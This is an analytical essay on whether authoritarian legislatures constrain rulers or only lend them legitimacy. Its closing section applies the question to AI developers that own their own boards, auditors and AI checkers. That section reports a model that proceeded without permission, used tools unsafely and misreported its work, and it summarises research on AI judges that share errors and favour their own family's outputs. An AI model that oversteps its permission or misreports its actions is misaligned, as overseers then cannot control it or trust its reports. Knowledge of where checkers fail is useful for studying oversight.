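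Deputies introduced more than 22,000 bills of their own in the lower house, and about 2 per cent passed. They had more success amending government bills. Opposition members made up 32 per cent of the deputies whose amendments or replacement texts the house adopted, which is evidence against the idea that the MDB was only for show.

The Brazilian Congress was more useful to tenants than Argentina's commission. Congress removed an article barring future intervention in rents from the government's 1964 rent bill, while the commission left a similar article in place. A later Brazilian bill to consolidate the rent laws took almost five years, during which voters wrote to deputies demanding protection. Brazilian deputies had to worry about elections and the press, whereas Argentine officers could ignore anyone without influence in the armed forces. How often a legislature refuses bills is therefore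 a poor guide to whose interests it protects.

### Other explanations for the pattern

In *Legislative Institutions and Performance in Authoritarian Regimes*, Bonvecchi and Simison (2017) first explained the difference between Argentina and Spain by the form of the executive, arguing that legislatures have more influence when a group governs than when one person does. In the newer theory, balanced factions lead to both a collective executive and a strong legislature. Argentina had a junta and Spain had Franco, so both explanations fit those two countries equally well. Brazil helps to distinguish them because the influence of its Congress rose and fell under a series of single presidents, which the form of the executive alone cannot explain. The only exception to one-person rule was a two-month period in 1969, when the three military ministers governed together as a junta.

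Decree power could also explain why Argentina's commission refused more bills. Argentina's president had to send it every bill, including those his colleagues hated, while Franco and Brazil's presidents could bypass their legislatures by decree. This would lower the number of refusals even if the factions were the same. Bonvecchi and Simison could reply that Argentina's armed services denied the president decree power because they were evenly matched. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of decree power from that of the balance between factions.

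The unelected body in Argentina stopped the largest share of bills, so elections do not explain the ranking. Foreign pressure, economic crisis and the length of each regime could all have played a part. Argentina's dictatorship lasted under eight years, while Franco's parliament lasted more than thirty.

The theory also changed as the project added cases. When Bonvecchi and Simison were preparing to add Brazil in 2022–23, a project summary at the Kellogg Institute still gave the form of the executive as the explanation. A case that prompts a revision cannot also serve as an independent test of the revised theory. A fourth country would be a more convincing test, particularly if researchers rated its factions before looking at what happened to its bills.

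Those ratings are difficult to make. In Argentina, the balance looks different depending on whether one counts the three armed services or the four factions that historians have found in the army alone by 1978. Perez Quiroga points out that Bonvecchi and Simison relied on well-established national histories to identify factions, and that many regimes have no such agreed history. In China or Russia today, outsiders often infer who is strong from who gets their way. If they infer from a unanimous vote that one faction dominates, they cannot then use that faction's dominance to explain the vote.

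## Whether the form of consent creates legitimacy

Archives can show what a regime did with its bills, but not whether people outside it accepted a law more readily because a legislature had passed it. Few studies have compared reactions to the same decision with and without a legislature's approval, and hardly any have checked whether behaviour changes along with opinions.

### Leaving the legislature out

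The closest thing to a direct test is a pair of survey experiments in Egypt and the United States, reported in *Respect the Process* (Chu and Williamson 2025). According to PoliSciData's *Unilateral Executive Power Backfires*, the experiments varied whether an executive made domestic and foreign policy alone or through the legislature. In both countries, people approved less of an executive who acted alone, even when they supported his party. Chu and Williamson find evidence that people objected because they thought excluding the legislature violated democratic procedure. Approval fell less when people knew that most of the public favoured the policy, so a ruler probably benefits most from a legislative vote when his policy is unpopular.

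Egypt's parliament rarely obstructs the president. In 2016 it approved almost all of 342 decree-laws without revision and with very little discussion (Hamzawy 2016, *Egypt's Parliament Opens the Door for More Repression*). It later voted to uphold an agreement that Egyptian courts had annulled, which gave Saudi Arabia two islands at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba. President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi signed the agreement, and the Supreme Constitutional Court then suspended the earlier rulings. Khalil (2024), in *This Country Has Laws*, treats the dispute as a turning point in relations between the regime and the courts.

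Egyptians therefore seem to approve less of a president who bypasses parliament, even when it would almost certainly have agreed with him. But some respondents may have imagined a parliament that could refuse, or taken its approval as a sign that many other Egyptians agreed. An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling half the respondents how rarely the parliament refuses anything. The Egyptian experiment appears to be the only published one in an authoritarian state that varies whether the legislature approves, and it measures approval of the executive rather than willingness to obey the policy.

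### Formal rules and answered questions in China

A vote in a rubber-stamp legislature turns an instruction from the leadership into a formal law. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, tested whether a formal rule is more acceptable than an informal instruction. In spring 2021 they asked 1,040 urban Chinese internet users to read four stories in which an invented "Country W" restricted street vendors, firework sales, online television or posts on internet forums.

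In the television story, a streaming platform removes a popular South Korean series, and a viewer called Mr Zhang asks why. Some respondents read that the regulator had issued a legal document with 20 standards. Others read that it had only passed on "the spirit of the meeting". The versions with a document also differed in whether the regulator published it, whether the regulator trained the platform's staff to apply it, and whether Mr Zhang got an answer. The platform removed a tenth of its series in every version, so respondents had no reason to prefer one version for involving less censorship.

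Neither issuing formal rules nor publishing them significantly changed how legitimate people thought the action was. Training the enforcers raised the legitimacy rating by about 0.15 standard deviations, and answering the person affected raised it by about 0.3. Both effects are modest compared with the normal spread of answers, which is what a standard deviation measures. In a second survey of 420 people, answering the person affected helped just as much when there was no formal rule.

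This is some evidence against the idea that legal form makes a decision acceptable. The respondents cared about how officials applied a rule and whether anyone explained it, and a legislature's vote doesn't guarantee that officials will apply a rule well or explain it. However, the rules came from a regulator, and people might respond differently to a vote by a national congress. The respondents were also judging a foreign government they had just read about, so it was safer for them to answer honestly, but the researchers learned less about how they saw their own government.

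Different expectations may explain the apparent conflict with the Egyptian result. Egyptians may regard a vote in parliament as the normal procedure and resent its absence, while Chinese readers may see nothing unusual when a regulator acts on an internal instruction. If so, a ruler who has taught people to expect a vote must keep holding one, but a ruler who has never held one would gain little by starting.

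Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, showed a random selection of respondents the websites through which China's National People's Congress invites public participation. Among less educated, politically excluded respondents, those who saw the websites were more satisfied with the regime and more likely to think the government was responsive than those who didn't. He found no such effect among other respondents. Educated people may have already known that they could comment, or doubted that anyone would act on their comments.

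Truex's respondents did not have to take part in a consultation, so the study measures the effect of learning that the opportunity exists. That effect is probably the relevant one for a ruler who wants to impress a large population, most of whom will never comment on a bill. But the benefit came from appearing to ask people's opinion, not from the deputies' vote, and greater satisfaction does not necessarily mean greater obedience. *Shoring Up Autocracy*, a study of similar technologies in Russia, cites Truex's work as an exception to a general lack of evidence about their effect on public opinion.

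A legal institution may also fail to persuade anyone. In *Autocratic Legalism, Partisanship, and Popular Legitimation in Authoritarian Cameroon*, Letsa and Morse (2023) described to respondents the arrest and trial of an opposition minister suspected of corruption, and reminded some of them that the country had a special tribunal for such cases. The reminder did not sway supporters of either the regime or the opposition. A court that tries individuals differs from a legislature, but the result gives reason to doubt that legal procedure always helps.

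### Turnout and trust in Russia

Arbuzova (2025), in *Fraud and Legitimacy*, asked why Russia's authorities inflate the results of elections they are certain to win. Her experiment on Russian voters measured both their attitudes and their willingness to comply. It concerned elections to the State Duma, not votes inside it. In the summer of 2024, she surveyed 1,603 people by telephone, asking them questions about politics and then having them imagine that a Duma election was being held the next day.

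One group heard nothing about the result. The others heard that turnout was either 38 or 66 per cent, and half of them also heard that the leading party had won 72 per cent of the vote. Compared with hearing nothing, hearing only about the low turnout reduced trust in the resulting government by 0.77 points on a ten-point scale, and hearing only about the high turnout raised it by 0.68 points.

Those averages combine groups that responded very differently. Among people who had said they would vote for United Russia, news of low turnout cut trust by about 1.2 points. Among the rest, the fall was about 0.3 points and could easily have been due to chance. People who thought officials often falsified the count did not respond to turnout either. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?*, a February 2026 summary of the experiment, concludes that autocrats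 may have to concentrate on reinforcing their existing support.

The effect also depended on what people expected, which seemed to matter more than the turnout figure itself. Before hearing the invented result, they had tried to recall turnout at the 2021 election, and their average guess was 59 per cent. Trust fell by about half a point for every ten percentage points that the low figure was below a person's guess.

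If citizens judge legislatures in the same way, they would react little to a near-unanimous vote and strongly to an unexpectedly close one, as rivals in the elite would. The Russian experiment doesn't test this. Its closest equivalent to the size of a majority is the leading party's vote share. Telling respondents that share as well as the turnout made no significant difference, perhaps because the share they were given, 72 per cent, was close to the 65 per cent that the average respondent remembered.

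Arbuzova also asked respondents whether the government would represent people's interests and whether they would comply with laws they disliked. She found no systematic effect on either, which the later summary omits. This is the best evidence here on the difference between belief and compliance, and it suggests that more trust did not bring more obedience. But the compliance questions came at the end of the interview and went only to people who disapproved of the law. That left between 548 and 751 answers across all five groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

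### Whether people answer honestly

A Russian who tells a telephone interviewer that he trusts the government may mean it, or he may be afraid that someone else is listening. Arbuzova's interviewers made 79,518 attempts, including calls to numbers that did not exist, to complete those 1,603 interviews. Quotas and weights can correct for a sample with too few villagers or young men, but not for one that is missing people who are too frightened to talk about politics.

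A list experiment lets respondents conceal their answer to a sensitive question. Suppose one group reads three harmless statements, and another reads the same three plus "I trust the national government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, about 60 per cent of the second group must agree with the extra statement. If 85 per cent say they trust the government when an interviewer asks directly, up to 25 per cent may be pretending. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found gaps of about that size in China in a study published in 2019. The method is also prone to error, since people count carelessly and may avoid the highest number because it reveals their answer.

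Random assignment removes part of the problem, because if fear adds one point to everybody's answer, the difference between two groups stays the same. But the problem remains if the information itself changes how safe people feel. A Russian who hears that only 38 per cent voted might decide that the government is weak and that it is safe to be frank. His stated trust would then fall even though his opinion had not changed. The effect was also largest among people who said they supported United Russia, a group that would include anyone who claimed to support the party to hide his opposition. The election was imaginary, so it probably didn't make respondents feel much safer, but the experiment can't rule this out.

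### Obedience without belief

A regime may find insincerity useful, even though it is a nuisance to pollsters. Wedeen (2004), in *Acting “As If”*, repeats a story she heard during fieldwork in Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled until 2000. An officer visiting a regiment ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. The first said he saw the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. The second said he saw the leader crush the sun in his hand and then light up the world with his own face. Wedeen heard the story a few days after the event was supposed to have happened. Even if some details are untrue, the story illustrates that the soldiers knew what kind of dream to report.

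Wedeen argued in a 1999 book that the regime cared less about being believed than about making people act as if they believed. A Syrian who repeated an absurd slogan showed that he would obey, and he added to the pressure on his neighbours. They heard him praise Assad and could not tell what he really thought, so people who privately agreed with one another remained isolated. The slogans also taught people what they could safely say in public. An absurd claim may even show obedience better than a plausible one, which people might repeat because they agree with it.

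A legislature's near-unanimous vote could have the same effect. When deputies all publicly approve a law they dislike, they learn only that their colleagues will conform. Citizens who watch them may conclude that resistance is pointless. This would explain why rulers hold votes that nobody believes in. But Wedeen studied a personality cult, so extending her argument to legislatures is an inference.

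Wedeen's evidence that Syrians saw through the cult is stronger than her evidence of how much obedience it produced. Syria also had an extensive secret police and prisons full of the regime's opponents, so people might have obeyed just as readily without the slogans. The symbols did not work only in Assad's favour, because Syrians also used them in jokes and other mockery. In a 2015 preface to her book, *Ambiguities of Domination*, Wedeen discusses the uprising that began in 2011 and questions whether "legitimacy" is useful at all for understanding such regimes.

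In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains why the same pretence can end suddenly. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition they need to see before they join in. It depends on how much they dislike the regime, how much lying bothers them and what harm they expect from dissenting.

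Suppose an assembly has ten deputies. One always votes no. Two vote no once they see two others do so, and the next six need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight dissenters respectively. The last deputy is completely loyal. Only the first deputy votes no, so every vote is 9 to 1 for the ruler. Now suppose one of the deputies who needed to see two dissenters becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one. He joins the first, which brings in the other deputy who was waiting for two, and so on until the vote is 9 to 1 against the ruler. A small change in one deputy reversed the result, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier votes.

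East Germany's parliament had approved the ruling party's policies for decades, usually unanimously. On 1 December 1989, three weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, the same deputies deleted the party's leading role from the constitution, again with almost no dissent. Some had presumably wanted to do so for years, but the party's new leaders had accepted the change, so others may have been obeying again. Kuran acknowledges that after a regime falls, former supporters have good reason to claim that they secretly opposed it. His theory explains why outsiders fail to predict revolutions, but for the same reason it is hard to test in advance.

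### Debate as a display

Paul Schuler argues in *United Front* (2021) that the main purpose of Vietnam's assembly is to project the regime's strength to the public, even though its deputies question ministers on television, which seems a poor way to display unity. Schuler had studied those questions with Edmund Malesky. The party decides which subjects to delegate to the government, and deputies can debate those openly. According to Williamson and Magaloni, who summarise an earlier article by Schuler, this lets the party hold officials to account and influence whom the public blames when policy fails. Deputies question the minister rather than the party leaders who appointed him, so he is the one who looks incompetent if he can't explain the telephone bills.

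Schuler's account differs from the one in which deputies inform the ruler. On Schuler's view, much of the criticism is one part of the regime attacking another, and is meant for the public. A simple test would be to check whether deputies' criticism falls on subjects that the party keeps for itself, and whether people who watch a question session blame the minister more and the party less. The first concerns what deputies do and is much easier to establish than the second. The scorecard experiment gives little reason to expect the second, since publicity about deputies' work did not make voters more confident in the assembly.

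A president can use parliament in a similar way. Egypt's parliament passed a new Criminal Procedure Code, but on 21 September 2025 Sisi refused to sign it and sent it back for revision. Human Rights Watch's *Egypt's Parliament Should Open New Era of Consultation* (2025) called the move rare and unexpected, and said that parliaments under Sisi had acted as a rubber stamp for nearly a decade. Sisi may have had real objections to the draft. But refusing to sign it also let him appear to defend citizens' rights against a careless parliament, which he could not have done if he governed by decree.

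### The German Enabling Act of March 1933

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a law that allowed Adolf Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, although many histories give 441. The constitution required two thirds of the members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote in favour. Hitler's Nazis and their nationalist allies held only 340 of the 647 seats.

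After a fire at the Reichstag building in February, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties, and the police had arrested thousands of Communists. All 81 Communist deputies and many of the 26 missing Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting and lined the walls inside. Hermann Göring, who presided, had the rules changed so that deputies who stayed away without an excuse counted as present, which stopped the opposition from blocking the vote by leaving. Hitler also promised the Catholic Centre Party that he would respect the churches and the courts. Its 72 deputies present voted yes, and only the Social Democrats voted no.

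The government needed either the exclusions or the Centre's votes, but not both. If every missing deputy had attended and voted no, the government's 444 votes out of 647 would still have been just over two thirds. If the Centre had voted no while the missing deputies were locked out, the government would have had 372 of 538 votes, also just over two thirds. If both groups had voted no, it would have had 57 per cent and lost. This assumes that nobody else voted yes out of fear, which is doubtful given the men along the walls.

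Two weeks later the cabinet used its new power to issue a law for dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants. Officials who signed the dismissal letters could cite a statute that rested on a vote of parliament. Someone in the government evidently still valued the formality in later years, because the regime renewed the Enabling Act in 1937, 1939 and 1943, when no one in Germany could have challenged it for governing without it.

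Historians disagree about how much this appearance of legality achieved. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought it crucial because civil servants, judges and officers could more easily serve a government they might have resisted had it seized power openly. Richard Evans, in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003), stresses that Göring's handling of the quorum had no basis in law. These views are compatible, since officials could have relied on an illegal vote. The lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, who practised in Berlin until 1938, gave more weight to the emergency decree issued after the fire, calling it the constitution of the Third Reich. The police needed that decree, rather than the Enabling Act, to lock up opponents without trial.

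The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that German lawyers had been defenceless against statutes with criminal content because their training taught them that "a law is a law". If he was right, the form of consent mattered enormously. Later legal historians, among them Bernd Rüthers and Ingo Müller, pointed to the many judges who stretched or ignored old statutes to reach results the Nazis wanted, and so were not obeying the law's form. Radbruch's explanation also suited the profession after the war, since a judge who had merely applied the law looked better than one who had agreed with it. Judges could have made the same rulings out of career interest, fear or conviction.

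The deputies themselves may be the best-documented audience. In the Centre Party's private meeting before the vote, a minority around the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning opposed the law, then voted for it in the chamber for the sake of party unity. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff argues in *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) that threats alone do not explain such a surrender. The deputies did not know what would happen to them if they resisted, so they looked to one another for guidance, and each deputy's hesitation encouraged the others to give in. This is close to Kuran's account, except that these deputies were giving up the power to refuse anything in future.

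### How strong the evidence is for each audience

Experiments provide reasonable evidence that procedure affects what citizens say about a government, though the effects are modest and often confined to particular groups. Only the Egyptian experiment concerns a legislature's approval in an authoritarian state. The evidence that the form of consent makes citizens more obedient is much weaker, and the one study here that examined this found no clear effect.

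The evidence that legal form affects officials and judges is historical. A statute plausibly makes an order easier for them to carry out, and the Nazi regime acted as though it did. But nobody has compared similar officials who received the same order as a law and as a decree, and those who later explained their obedience had reason to blame the law.

The claim that the form of consent creates legitimacy with foreign governments is mostly assertion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Dictators Always Pretend to Love the Law* claims that legal form helps rulers such as Sisi deflect foreign criticism, and describes Egyptian officials replying that independent judges jailed the country's prisoners. This shows that officials use the argument, but not that it changes what foreign governments do.

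There is even less evidence about rivals within the elite. The deputies Ermakoff studied watched each other closely and adjusted what they did, so a vote can clearly influence the people taking part. It is unknown whether a general or minister outside the chamber abandons a plot after seeing a unanimous result, and interviews are unlikely to reveal it.

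## Approval bodies and AI checkers owned by an AI developer

A board, a safety committee or an auditor may have to approve a model before an AI developer releases it, and developers increasingly use one AI system to check another. A single developer can own the system that proposes an action, the system that evaluates it and the body that approves it. The developer then resembles a ruler who drafts the bills and chooses the deputies. But nobody has tested whether findings about legislatures apply to AI developers, so every parallel is an inference.

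### Dividing the work

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed dividing work among separate AI systems. Some models would generate several plans, others would criticise them and help people choose, and others would carry out limited tasks on a fixed budget and schedule. Drexler contrasts this with the single powerful agent often imagined in discussions of AI risk, which acts on its own internal and possibly secret plans. Separate systems have to pass each plan from one to the next in a form that people may also be able to read. He thinks the arrangement suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already need many skills coordinated over time.

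Drexler's model describes roles but not which systems fill them. He says large models could in principle perform any or all of the roles, so a developer could build every part from copies of one model. He asks for "diverse" critics, which copies would hardly be, but he doesn't specify who should choose the critics or who could replace them. Argentina's nine officers would probably have approved far more bills if they had come from the president's own staff instead of three rival armed services.

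One reader of Drexler's post objected that choosing between finished plans gives people very little control. Picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits (4 bytes) of information about what the chooser wants, while a plan for a difficult task may contain thousands of bytes. By the same arithmetic, a choice among ten plans conveys about 3.3 bits, a yes-or-no vote at most one, and a vote by a body that approves 99 per cent of what it receives about 0.08. Almost everything in the plan therefore comes from whoever wrote it. These figures measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not its consequences, and a single refusal could still prevent a disaster. The reader recommended repeated feedback on drafts instead, which is closer to a legislature that can amend bills.

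### Boards, pledges and auditors

OpenAI's board once looked very independent. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, it chose its own new members, and its outside directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

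The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but the people who could have made the dismissal last sided with him. This fits Boix and Svolik's theory that a body can restrain a ruler only if its members have power of their own. The case is weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

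In February 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, because a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so a pledge with this exception applies mainly when pausing would do the company little harm. Such a pledge is as weak as a presidential term limit when the president controls the body that can amend it.

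In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

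A check owned by the developer therefore led to a refusal, and probably an expensive one, since OpenAI and Anthropic are competing hard for business customers. The closest parallel among the legislatures may be Franco's Cortes, if Franco did drop bills because his own deputies had tried to amend them. In both cases the owner made the decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety rules, the company's leaders decide after hearing from an internal advisory group, but the board can overrule them.

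A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interests at least partly aligned with its safety standards. A harder test would be a model that pleased its customers and was dangerous mainly to other people. It is also hard to know how typical the refusal was, because outsiders hear about the releases that a company announces it has shelved but rarely learn how many models did badly on a test and were released anyway.

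OpenAI has since described more of its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this wording does not oblige anyone to ask for a review. The committee can still halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

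On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for outside checks on how the companies control their AI models. The accord is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to control and monitor its models, and have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check those controls. An independent committee of its board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

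At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, and those audits can still be useful. But financial auditors work to common standards and can lose their licences, whereas the signatories of the accord still have to work out their standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who audits the AI auditors, although her own firm sells AI audits.

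Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the developer will no longer choose whether to have one. But it keeps most of its control if it can still choose the auditor and ignore a bad report.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Its existing members | The outside directors held no shares | Nobody formally, but employees and Microsoft in practice |
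| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic, which wrote it | Anthropic, which would have borne the cost of a pause | Anthropic, by changing the policy |
| OpenAI's safety testers in 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Each company, with its board committee overseeing repairs |

### AI systems that make the same mistakes

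Unlike a deputy who knowingly approves a bad bill, an AI checker may approve a bad plan because it does not detect the flaw. This risk is greatest if the system that wrote the plan tends to miss the same flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, give the same wrong answer. The study compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. Pairs of the 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Pairs of the 349 models did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

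Random guessing is a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figure, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. This could partly explain the finding that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 points more in the larger group and 2.2 points more in the smaller one.

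Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a developer's newest system is better than its checker, the checker could therefore reject good work as well as approve bad work.

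*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Its measure of similarity builds on a simpler one that adjusts for chance. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If this instead happens on 91 per cent of questions, the simpler measure gives a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and account for the probability each model gives to each option.

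Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. The smaller Qwen model did worse on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 41 per cent right compared with the Llama model's 51 per cent.

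Better models might be more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher scores. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The adjustment is imperfect because it used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked written answers. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without making it worse. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

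*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer AI judges from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. The judges were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures are imprecise because each judge made only about 30 errors, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68. On 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of answers, average accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60.

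Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two of the most capable models were about as correlated when the models came from different companies (0.42) as when both were Google's Gemini models (0.40). This suggests that shared errors are not mainly a problem of ownership. A developer that used a rival's best model as its checker would not control how the checker was trained, but it might still gain little protection against shared mistakes. Pairing one of these models with a smaller one that anyone can download produced a correlation of 0.07, but the smaller models were right only 66 per cent of the time.

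Adding more judges does not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Kohli used a standard formula in which *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

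Here "right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the annotators split 51 to 49 on a sentence, nine models that side with the minority have made only a small mistake. Kohli controls for this by comparing items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and most of the correlation remains. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models shared errors with a different kind of AI judge, but its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters.

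Evidence that AI judges favour their own work is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that a difference in scores can reflect quality as well as bias, because a company's models may write better answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different models rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written the answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

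*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested models on customer complaints. All four AI judges gave the largest advantage to models from their own family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind among its judges. A developer would need to measure the bias for each checker and task.

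### What another checker adds

The next table shows how shared errors would affect a hypothetical developer whose system produces 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are bad. A plan goes ahead only if every checker approves it. A strong checker misjudges 8 per cent of both good and bad plans, and a weak one misjudges 34 per cent. If two checkers have error rates *p* and *q* and an error correlation of ρ, the probability that both misjudge a given plan is *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

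| Checkers | Error correlation | Bad plans approved, of 1,000 | Good plans refused, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong | None | 80 | 720 |
| Two strong, independent | 0 | 6 | 1,382 |
| Two strong, similar | 0.56 | 48 | 1,011 |
| Two strong, identical | 1 | 80 | 720 |
| One strong, one weak but different | 0.07 | 36 | 3,454 |

An independent second checker would stop 74 of the 80 bad plans that got past the first, but one similar to the first would stop only 32. The weak checker stops more than 32 because it is wrong about different plans than the first checker is. It also refuses more than a third of the good plans, so a developer would probably have to send the disputed ones to people. The error rates and correlations in the last row and the "similar" row come from Hossain and colleagues, whose judges chose between pairs of answers, so the numbers for real plans could be quite different.

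### Where the comparison with legislatures holds

A developer that owns its AI checker controls its appointment, agenda and replacement more firmly than a ruler controls a legislature's. The developer trains or selects the checker, decides which plans it sees and what question it must answer, and can replace it overnight. Brazil's generals had to expel deputies in public, but a developer can retrain a model without telling anyone.

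A developer could end up with a rubber stamp this way without wanting one. In an invented example, a developer compares two versions of a checker on the same plans. Version A refuses 60 plans, of which 40 are bad. Version B refuses 30, of which 18 are bad. Both catch the same 16 obvious flaws, and the company's staff don't recognise the other, subtler ones. To them, only 27 per cent of A's refusals look justified, against 53 per cent of B's. They keep B because it seems to raise fewer false alarms, and so lose 22 correct refusals. After several such rounds the approval rate will have risen, and everyone involved can sincerely believe that the checker has improved. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

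A near-perfect approval rate is a poor guide to whether an AI checker is a rubber stamp, as it is for a legislature. The developer may be submitting few bad plans, or holding back those it expects the checker to refuse.

### Where it breaks down

Deputies sometimes have voters, a region, a union or an army behind them, and theories of co-optation and power-sharing depend on that support. An AI checker has no constituency or faction to bargain for, so its owner does not need to offer it a company, a ministry or a seat to win its cooperation, and need not fear a revolt after breaking a promise to it. Argentina's commission could refuse bills because its factions balanced one another, and models that one company trains therefore lack what made those refusals possible. A similar balance may exist among the company's people, as when OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the directors.

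That leaves information and legitimation as the likely reasons for a developer to keep a checker, and most developers probably want both. A developer that wants to find its own mistakes needs a checker that refuses bad plans, while a developer that mainly wants to reassure customers or regulators may be content with one that approves. To judge which reason matters more, outsiders could look at whether the developer changes its plans after a refusal and whether it publishes how often the checker misses flaws that testers have planted.

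Developers also face outside forces that many rulers have escaped. A court can hold a company liable for harm, and the company's leaders do not appoint the judges. Customers can move to a competitor. But competition also discourages caution. A company that delays a model may lose business to one that doesn't, and Anthropic's exception to its pledge was about rivals.

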